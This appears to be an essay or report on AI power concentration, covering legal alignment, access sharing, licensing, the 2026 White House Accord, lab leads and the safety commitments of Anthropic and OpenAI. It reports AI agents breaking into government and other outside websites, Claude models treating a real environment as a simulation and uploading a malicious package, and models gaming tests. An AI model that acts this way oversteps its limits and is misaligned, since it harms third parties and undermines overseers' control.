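*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when AI does them faster or on a vast scale. For example, a citizen may write to a legislator, but no law anticipates a company using AI to write a million different letters to each legislator. Legislators could update the law, but probably not as fast as the AI can act.

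One possible remedy is to train AI to accept the law as a standard for its own conduct, so that it respects the purpose of a rule and doesn't merely avoid penalties. Researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably. They would also struggle to tell whether they had succeeded, since AI systems often score well on a test without doing what the test's designers wanted.

AI that put the law first would restrain a company more than a government, because a ruling party can rewrite the criminal law and a chief executive can't. A president can also claim emergency powers that lawyers will argue about for months, and the AI would need some way to decide whose reading of the law to follow in the meantime.

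### Sharing capabilities and dividing up the army's suppliers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent groups access to powerful AI, so that no small group has it alone. These could include legislatures, courts, auditors and other companies. They would only need to be able to use the model when checking someone else's work, and would not need permission to sell or publish it.

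Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action from a government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action. Otherwise, a tax authority could overwhelm a taxpayer who had a weaker model. The same principle would also make sense for auditors who check a company's models for hidden loyalties.

Access to a model alone doesn't make a body independent, however. A legislature whose majority always supports the president won't use its model to investigate the president. A court with a few hundred copies of a model may be slow to work out what a company did with a few million copies.

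Armies could protect themselves by buying AI from several suppliers. In Davidson's example, one company's AI controls a robot and another's can shut it down. A supplier that wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would then have to corrupt its competitor's system too. This works only if the suppliers are separate. If both used the leading company's AI to write their software, one dishonest developer could compromise both. The safeguard would also be weakest when an army most needed it, because a general facing an enemy with excellent AI would be reluctant to put a second-rate system in charge of half the drones just to avoid relying on one supplier.

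Buying autonomous weapons from several companies does little to restrain a president who commands all of them. Amodei therefore wants these weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps with a legal panel or the courts controlling an off switch. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. An enemy could try to seize the off switch, and a president could threaten the judges who control it. But a plotter would then have to win over or frighten people outside the chain of command, which an automated army would otherwise make unnecessary.

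### Inspectors, licences and appeals

Both of Cotra's proposals depend on outsiders who can see what a company is doing. Amodei wants permanent evaluators inside every American frontier developer. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Altman agreed in September 2026 and committed OpenAI to having them.

There is already some evidence that outsiders can find problems a company misses. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed.

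Embedded evaluators could restrain executives as well as engineers if they could read the record of what executives asked the models to do. But a company that chooses and pays its evaluators can pick lenient ones, and confidentiality agreements could stop them from warning the public. Evaluators who specialise in finding misaligned AI may not think to look for a misbehaving chief executive. And unless they have further legal powers, evaluators can only report what they find.

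Amodei's licensing proposal would give such findings legal force. He says Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft safety in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private firm that the government authorises and inspects.

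The proposal would also restrain officials. They could block a model only because of those four dangers, and the law would protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Without such limits, an administration could delay the products of companies it disliked and approve its friends' models with little scrutiny.

Amodei admits that fixed safety rules become outdated. He says that under Anthropic's own voluntary policy, a rigid list of requirements could easily lead the company to devote 95% of its effort to things that turn out to matter very little. A law is much harder to revise than a company's policy. Aviation is also an imperfect model for regulating AI, because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may behave better when an inspector is watching.

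For anyone worried about gatekeepers, the larger gap is that the government's main power would be over releasing a model, which wouldn't apply to a company that kept its best AI for itself. The tests could still usefully warn officials that the company had a model able to automate AI research. But the four dangers don't include an executive using obedient AI to gain power.

Current American policy is much weaker than what Amodei wants. In May 2026 the government had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order the following month set up a wider framework for these reviews. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that participation is voluntary and that the order creates no licence or approval requirement.

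The order also gives a good reason to publish the criteria for access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using tests that may be classified. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public still did not know the thresholds, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. Only a few companies attended the briefing on the framework, and smaller laboratories feared that the framework would entrench the largest ones.

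A company or agency that restricts access to a model could publish its conditions, give reasons for each refusal and let an independent body quickly overrule it on appeal. Some details would stay secret, because publishing them could help a criminal write a convincing application. The company or agency could also write criteria so vague that it never lost an appeal, and customers might be afraid to complain about their only supplier. An appeals system also wouldn't help when a company keeps a model entirely for its own use, because nobody outside the company could apply for access.

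### When one check weakens another

Cotra's duty to sell conflicts with the main reason for restricting access. If Anthropic had been required to offer Mythos Preview to anyone before using it to look for software flaws, criminals could have started looking at the same time. The company could have avoided this only by not using the model at all, which would have left the flaws unfixed for longer.

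Letting the company sell only to customers it had screened would solve that problem but make it a gatekeeper again. A better compromise might be to let a company use a dangerous model internally for a limited period while outside evaluators watch. An independent body would then choose the first customers, and rival developers and auditors could get access long before the public. The rule would do less for a small firm that wanted the model, but it would still prevent one company from having the best AI entirely to itself.

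Keeping several companies level also has drawbacks. Cotra says that a tighter race leaves less slack for work on keeping AI under control, and that such a balance would be hard to engineer precisely anyway. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the leader's safety level is its advantage divided by the second team's enmity. If enmity stayed at 1, a sharing rule that cut the advantage from 0.6 to 0.2 would therefore double the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

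But a sharing rule should also make losing less frightening, because the loser could still buy the winner's technology. If enmity fell from 1 to a third, the leader's safety level would be 0.2 divided by a third, or 0.6, the same as before the rule. In the model, forced sharing makes accidents more likely only if it reduces the leader's advantage proportionally more than it reduces rivals' fear of losing. Nobody has measured either effect, but the model does suggest that a rule the rivals trusted would be safer than an equally strict one they expected the leader to evade.

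Licensing can conflict with the aim of having several suppliers, since a small developer may not be able to afford tests that a large one can easily pay for. Adding evaluators and independent users also increases the number of people who could leak a model or have it stolen from them. A government that wanted all of these checks would therefore have to accept less of each.

### The White House Accord

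The checks American companies have agreed to are modest. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

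The Accord has four layers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and should make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and get problems fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator should also check the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them. The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

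After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have board committees review their compliance by the same day.

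Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, doubts that the Accord will change much. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. Martin adds that the Accord doesn't change their commercial incentives, so a company will still put its next dollar into capability if that earns more than safety does.

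Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy official, is more hopeful. He said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public commitment as deception. He also thinks the companies want to keep their promises, because a sceptical public won't use products it doesn't trust. The legal threat looks weak for the Accord itself, given Martin's point about the wording. The December deadlines are more useful, since a regulator can easily check whether a company hired an auditor by December 31.

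The auditors' reports will go to the companies' own boards. Görgen objects that no public authority receives them or can punish anyone for what they contain. A board's power depends on the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so the directors who would read an unfavourable report about his decisions owe their seats to him. The Accord also has no rules on who may use a model or what executives may do with one, so a company could comply with every layer and still refuse customers without explanation or keep its best AI for itself.

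Some of the same companies may soon write more of the rules. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, which would, among other things, define how developers report incidents. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on September 10 by writing to a public mailbox.

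## Could one company get far ahead and keep its best models to itself?

How much these weak checks matter depends on how far ahead one company can get. Close rivals weaken a company's control over access and leave a careful leader little time for safety work. Both the outcome Cotra fears and the one Anthropic hopes for therefore require a developer to gain and keep a long lead.

### How close the rivals are

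The leading American developers are almost level. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* compares their November models on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. At a more reasonable setting, the top models tie at 62 points. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found little difference on its own index, where the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159. The margins of error overlapped, so it was unclear which was best.

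Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a closed model on sale matched an open model's score and the day the open model's weights became public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates.

| Open-weight model | When measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | At release, July 2026 | 95 days |
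| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | At release, November 4 | 64 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | At release, December 1 | 175 days |
| Best open models, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open model in cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release, because under Raschka's method the lag increases daily until an open model posts a higher score. The figures at release therefore show the lag at its smallest.

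A lag measured in days also doesn't show how much progress developers make in that time. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six. He thought this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If developers improve their models twice as fast as they used to, a three-month lag represents as much progress as a six-month lag once did.

His estimate is longer than Raschka's 95 days partly because he thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice. Other evidence supports this. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not.

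The gap also varies widely between tasks. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Moonshot's own results for K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, the model scored 65.7, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a related test of scientific work, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1. On ExploitBench, which tests hacking, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 100.

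A hospital could therefore use Kimi for ordinary programming and lose very little, but it would lose much more if it needed to find flaws in its software before attackers did. It would also need hardware to run the model, which takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far more than a home computer could handle. If the hospital rented that hardware, it would depend on a cloud company instead.

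### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these comparisons start from the day a company releases a model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and there is now good evidence that at least one developer's private models get well ahead of the ones it sells.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what METR staff found in eleven weeks of examining internal data at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they learned of three recent unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July. So when METR published on November 5, Anthropic had had that model to itself for at least three months. If Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 internal for as long before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind at release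 rather than two.

Part of this hidden lead may have been short-lived, because Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report, may be one of the three models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei on an earlier lead. He wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

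Developers have recently begun to publish pretraining loss, including for unreleased models. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI released its figures in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says they show a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Microsoft then tested MAI-2 on the same text and got a loss of 0.819, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, so Microsoft was some way behind.

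Such direct comparisons are rare, because companies use different test texts and divide text into different units. The measure also misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes the company's figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his best example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Two companies could therefore get similar results on this measure even if one was far ahead.

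### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A small lead becomes a large one mainly if AI starts to speed up the leader's research, and METR's report is the best evidence so far that this has begun. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

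Outsiders could easily have missed the signs of a sustained acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the released models alone would also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, or things may have changed quickly. The October report deserves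 more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while he was speaking in an interview.

Google's experience also shows that AI can do much of the work without making the whole process much faster. Anthropic has started to publish how much of its research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast.

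Part of the difference may be exaggeration, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. Another part may come from work that AI has not sped up. Readers of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa discussed a simple case. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a ten-day project takes five and a half days, and even instant coding would only cut it to five.

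That limit disappears if AI also learns to choose experiments well. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and Google is not, Anthropic gains on Google each month by about a month of progress at the old pace. The gap between the models on sale has not grown that fast. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that it is accelerating too, after almost three years in which its pretraining barely improved. So far, it looks more like several companies are speeding up at slightly different times than like one company is speeding up alone.

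### What could stretch a lead or close it

Whether that continues depends partly on how well companies keep secrets. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable safety argument, but the secrecy also fits the condition that worried Kokotajlo, in which a leader makes important discoveries and shares few of them.

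Secrets leak, however. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. They can train on American models' answers, reuse methods that others have already shown to work, buy the same training tasks more cheaply and read researchers' blogs. Spies can steal the rest, and some ideas get out through talk at parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, which would mean that following closely cuts the American lead by about half.

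Employees also take ideas with them when they leave a company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Automating research could reduce this spread of ideas, because AI models don't leave to work for a competitor.

Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia and better defences against distillation could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. It also reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a newer version of the Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47.

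But training a top model takes less computing power than many people assume. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the minimum in California's definition of a frontier model. A rival with modest resources could afford a final training run of that size, but it would have more trouble paying for the many experiments that come first and for thousands of AI researchers working around the clock.

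ChinaTalk adds that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. A company with twice as many chips as its rival will therefore have models that are much less than twice as capable. This makes a runaway lead harder to achieve, unless AI research improves the efficiency of chip use faster than the computing power needed for each step grows.

A large customer base might give a leading company an advantage that open models can't easily match. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train their models directly on users' feedback. That advantage would go to a company that sells its best model widely, since one that kept it in-house would get feedback only from its own staff.

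### The commercial case for withholding a model

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz thinks a leading company might keep its best models to itself. In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in Big Technology in July 2026, he argued that a company's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is. A company with a large lead should sell access to its model at a high price. If several companies are tied, none can charge much for access, so each should sell products built on its model.

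A narrow lead, such as OpenAI and Anthropic had when he wrote, gives a company a reason to keep its best model to itself, because it will soon have to compete on products anyway. Selling the model in the meantime would let every other software firm build equally good products, while keeping it would benefit only the company's own products and might win customers who stay after rivals catch up. Both companies had already moved in this direction by selling their own tools, such as Codex and Claude Code.

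Competition might not keep access open. Kantrowitz says that Chinese open models, along with Google, Meta and SpaceX, have turned a contest between one or two companies into one between perhaps five, six or seven. That competition lowers the price of access and makes keeping a model private more attractive. A company may also withhold a model to slow its rivals, a motive Kantrowitz doesn't discuss. ChinaTalk's reasoning implies that rivals can't distil a model they can't use.

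Timing is a serious problem for this strategy. A developer with a three-month lead has three months before others can build the same products, and few companies could take over a market for accounting or medical software that quickly. Withholding models would work better with a longer lead, but Kantrowitz thinks a company with a long lead would do better to sell access to them.

Revenue is another obstacle. Kantrowitz accepts that the plan would probably destroy developers' revenue from selling access, a real concern for companies about to sell shares. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Because this revenue pays for chips, a company that gave up much of it could lose its lead to a rival that kept selling access.

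The most dangerous abilities may also be the most profitable to sell. In April, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that when attackers use a powerful model, defenders have to buy one at least as good. Litigants and financial traders likewise need models that match their rivals'. A company could charge banks worried about attacks a great deal for its best model, and would earn nothing by withholding it and letting a competitor supply them.

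Shareholders would object to losing sales, but they would be happy with the company withholding a model if that made its own products more valuable. In the week Kantrowitz wrote, Altman rejected the idea of withholding the best AI, saying he wanted "to put that in everyone's hands". His statement doesn't bind OpenAI, and it leaves open how soon everyone would get the model.

A company therefore seems unlikely to stop selling access entirely while rivals are this close. It could more easily sell everyone a good model and use a better one itself, since it would still earn money from sales. Anthropic did this for at least three months in 2026, whatever its reasons.

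### Four markets in which gatekeepers would differ

In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a policy adviser and a fellow at Mozilla, sets out four ways the market could develop, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build one. Gahntz is mainly interested in who would profit, but the four markets would also differ in who controls access.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Who could refuse access |
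|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Mostly cloud and chip companies |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few large developers, if they acted together |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | The leader in each field |
| Big AI | No | High | One or two leading developers |

Big AI is the only scenario that resembles the world Cotra fears. Gahntz says it is also the only one that would justify the very high valuations of frontier AI companies. Investors who pay those prices are in effect betting that the leaders will become hard to replace.

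The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit any one scenario neatly. For ordinary office work and programming, models are becoming interchangeable but remain expensive to build, as in the Brent Crude AI scenario. In hacking and advanced science, the leaders still have capabilities that others don't, which is closer to Big AI. Smith's essay is a reason not to assume that either pattern will last. In April he thought that two giants were pulling away and that Meta and xAI could not keep up, but by July Kantrowitz counted as many as seven contenders.

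Gahntz finds that chip and computing suppliers do well in all four. A country or company that worries only about model developers could therefore avoid depending on them but still end up dependent on those suppliers.

### Signs that a lead is becoming dangerous

Several developments would suggest that one company was moving beyond its rivals' reach:

- **Open models fall further behind on private tests.** A lag of a year or more in cybersecurity, up from six or seven months, would mean that copying no longer worked well.
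- **One developer accelerates alone.** METR has measured only Anthropic in this depth. If similar studies at OpenAI and Google found no speed-up, Anthropic's would be much more worrying.
- **Unreleased models pull away from the ones on sale.** A wait of three months matters more if the internal model is a whole generation better, or if each new model waits longer than the last.
- **A company moves computing power from paying customers to its own research.** That would suggest it valued what its AI could discover more than the revenue. Anthropic's new measurements include how it divides its computing power, so a change there should be visible.
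- **A company sells products that nobody can imitate and stops selling the model behind them.** This would be Kantrowitz's strategy in practice.

Most of these signs would appear inside a company first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the public report Anthropic issued in August, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public report with a private version that Anthropic let it read, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

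## Do careful companies stay careful once they lead?

When a company keeps its best model to itself for months, its own staff decide how thoroughly to test it, who may use it and what to tell the public. People who want a careful company to lead assume that those staff will keep deciding well once the company is rich and ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI both set out to be careful companies, and both now have records that can be used to check this assumption.

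### What would count as evidence

Warnings about AI are weak evidence of care, because a company can publish one and change nothing. Giving up revenue or its competitive position is better evidence, since a company that cared only about winning would rarely do so. Promises are harder to judge, because outsiders learn how reliable a promise is only when it starts to constrain the company. A company can easily promise to stop at a dangerous point that is years away. Even a company with a good record could change its mind next year, so it also matters whether anyone outside its management can make it keep its promises.

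A company's sacrifices are easy to misread. It may delay a model because the model is unsafe, the product is poor or the chips are late, and its announcement will probably emphasize safety whatever the reason. A large sacrifice can also achieve very little.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic first published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

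Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. It promises only what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The policy argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

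Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, although people easily got the impression that the commitments were irrevocable. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the promise was weaker than it sounded.

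Kaplan's reasoning is sound if rivals would carry on. But the new policy acknowledges that no developer had yet had to pause alone while others continued, so Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had faced that situation. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the dates with the company's valuation, which was about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion in the month it dropped it. The writer doesn't claim that money caused the change, and the dates can't prove it, but they are consistent with the worry that a promise becomes harder to keep as a company has more to lose.

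Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders therefore learn more than they used to but have fewer firm commitments to hold the company to. Some of the goals address the fear that insiders could misuse a model. For example, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for misbehaviour by staff as well as by models. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strict enough to bind a company's chief executive, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

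The definitions have changed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, was the fourth revision in under five months. In February, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, the threshold could be met either by AI replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or by progress reaching double the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. The new wording is more precise, but using the fastest earlier pace for comparison probably makes the test of progress harder to meet. METR's estimate for October was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a margin of error that includes 2. When a company changes a threshold shortly before reaching it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more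 convenient for the company.

OpenAI also backed away from its promises. Its 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. It has never done this for any rival. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

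Anthropic made a similar change ten months later. Although its founders distrusted OpenAI, both companies let their rivals' behaviour influence their own standards. This suggests that competition matters at least as much as the character of the people in charge.

### Break-ins during tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt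 by the models to conceal what they did.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, so the failure is less specific to Anthropic. But that is a poor excuse for a company that asks people to trust it because it is more careful than the others.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but it was franker in some places than in others. In a letter to Congress, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. METR also found that the public risk report understated how fast Anthropic was accelerating. Both cases suggest that although Anthropic publishes a lot, it can at first describe awkward facts more favourably than the evidence supports.

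### The share offering and the statement against Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, The Week's *Anthropic* reports. The magazine cites the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who compares the company with Facebook after its 2012 listing. Under pressure to make a profit, Mark Zuckerberg kept talking about connecting people while introducing features that kept them scrolling. A few weeks of trading is far too short a time to show whether Anthropic will do the same.

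The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It had at least 80 initial signatories, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI but boast to investors that it is their competitive advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's share-sale filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each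 Claude helps build the next.

The signatories agree on little else. Nate Soares runs a research institute that wants superintelligence development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon is a leading voice for speeding AI up. Others have business interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company, and Thomas Wolf's Hugging Face depends on open models. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) observes that the statement accuses the company of bad conduct and is not a technical test of its models. The statement's strongest support is in two public documents, the revised policy and the filing.

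The complaint about lobbying also draws on a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on matters such as incident reporting. Critics said it would weaken parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Public criticism evidently still influences Anthropic. The company soon said it would change the wording on state law, and by the end of November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

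Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

### What caution has cost

In October, Amodei answered his critics in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, the revised safety policy and the draft bill. Amodei called some of these ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and admitted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better. He then listed decisions from the past year in which he said Anthropic had given up a lot.

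Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law when regulation was unpopular, and it refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Its filters on biology questions are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. It delayed the general release of Mythos-class models by about four months. In February 2026, it clashed with the US Department of Defense, which wanted it to remove limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and The National reported that the legal battle continued into November.

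Of these examples, the dispute with the Pentagon is the most relevant to gatekeeping, because Anthropic risked its business to limit how a powerful customer could use AI against other people. Most of the others concern misuse by criminals or foreign states. But the dispute also shows a private company deciding what an elected government may do with a technology, which some people will find alarming even if they agree with Anthropic's limits.

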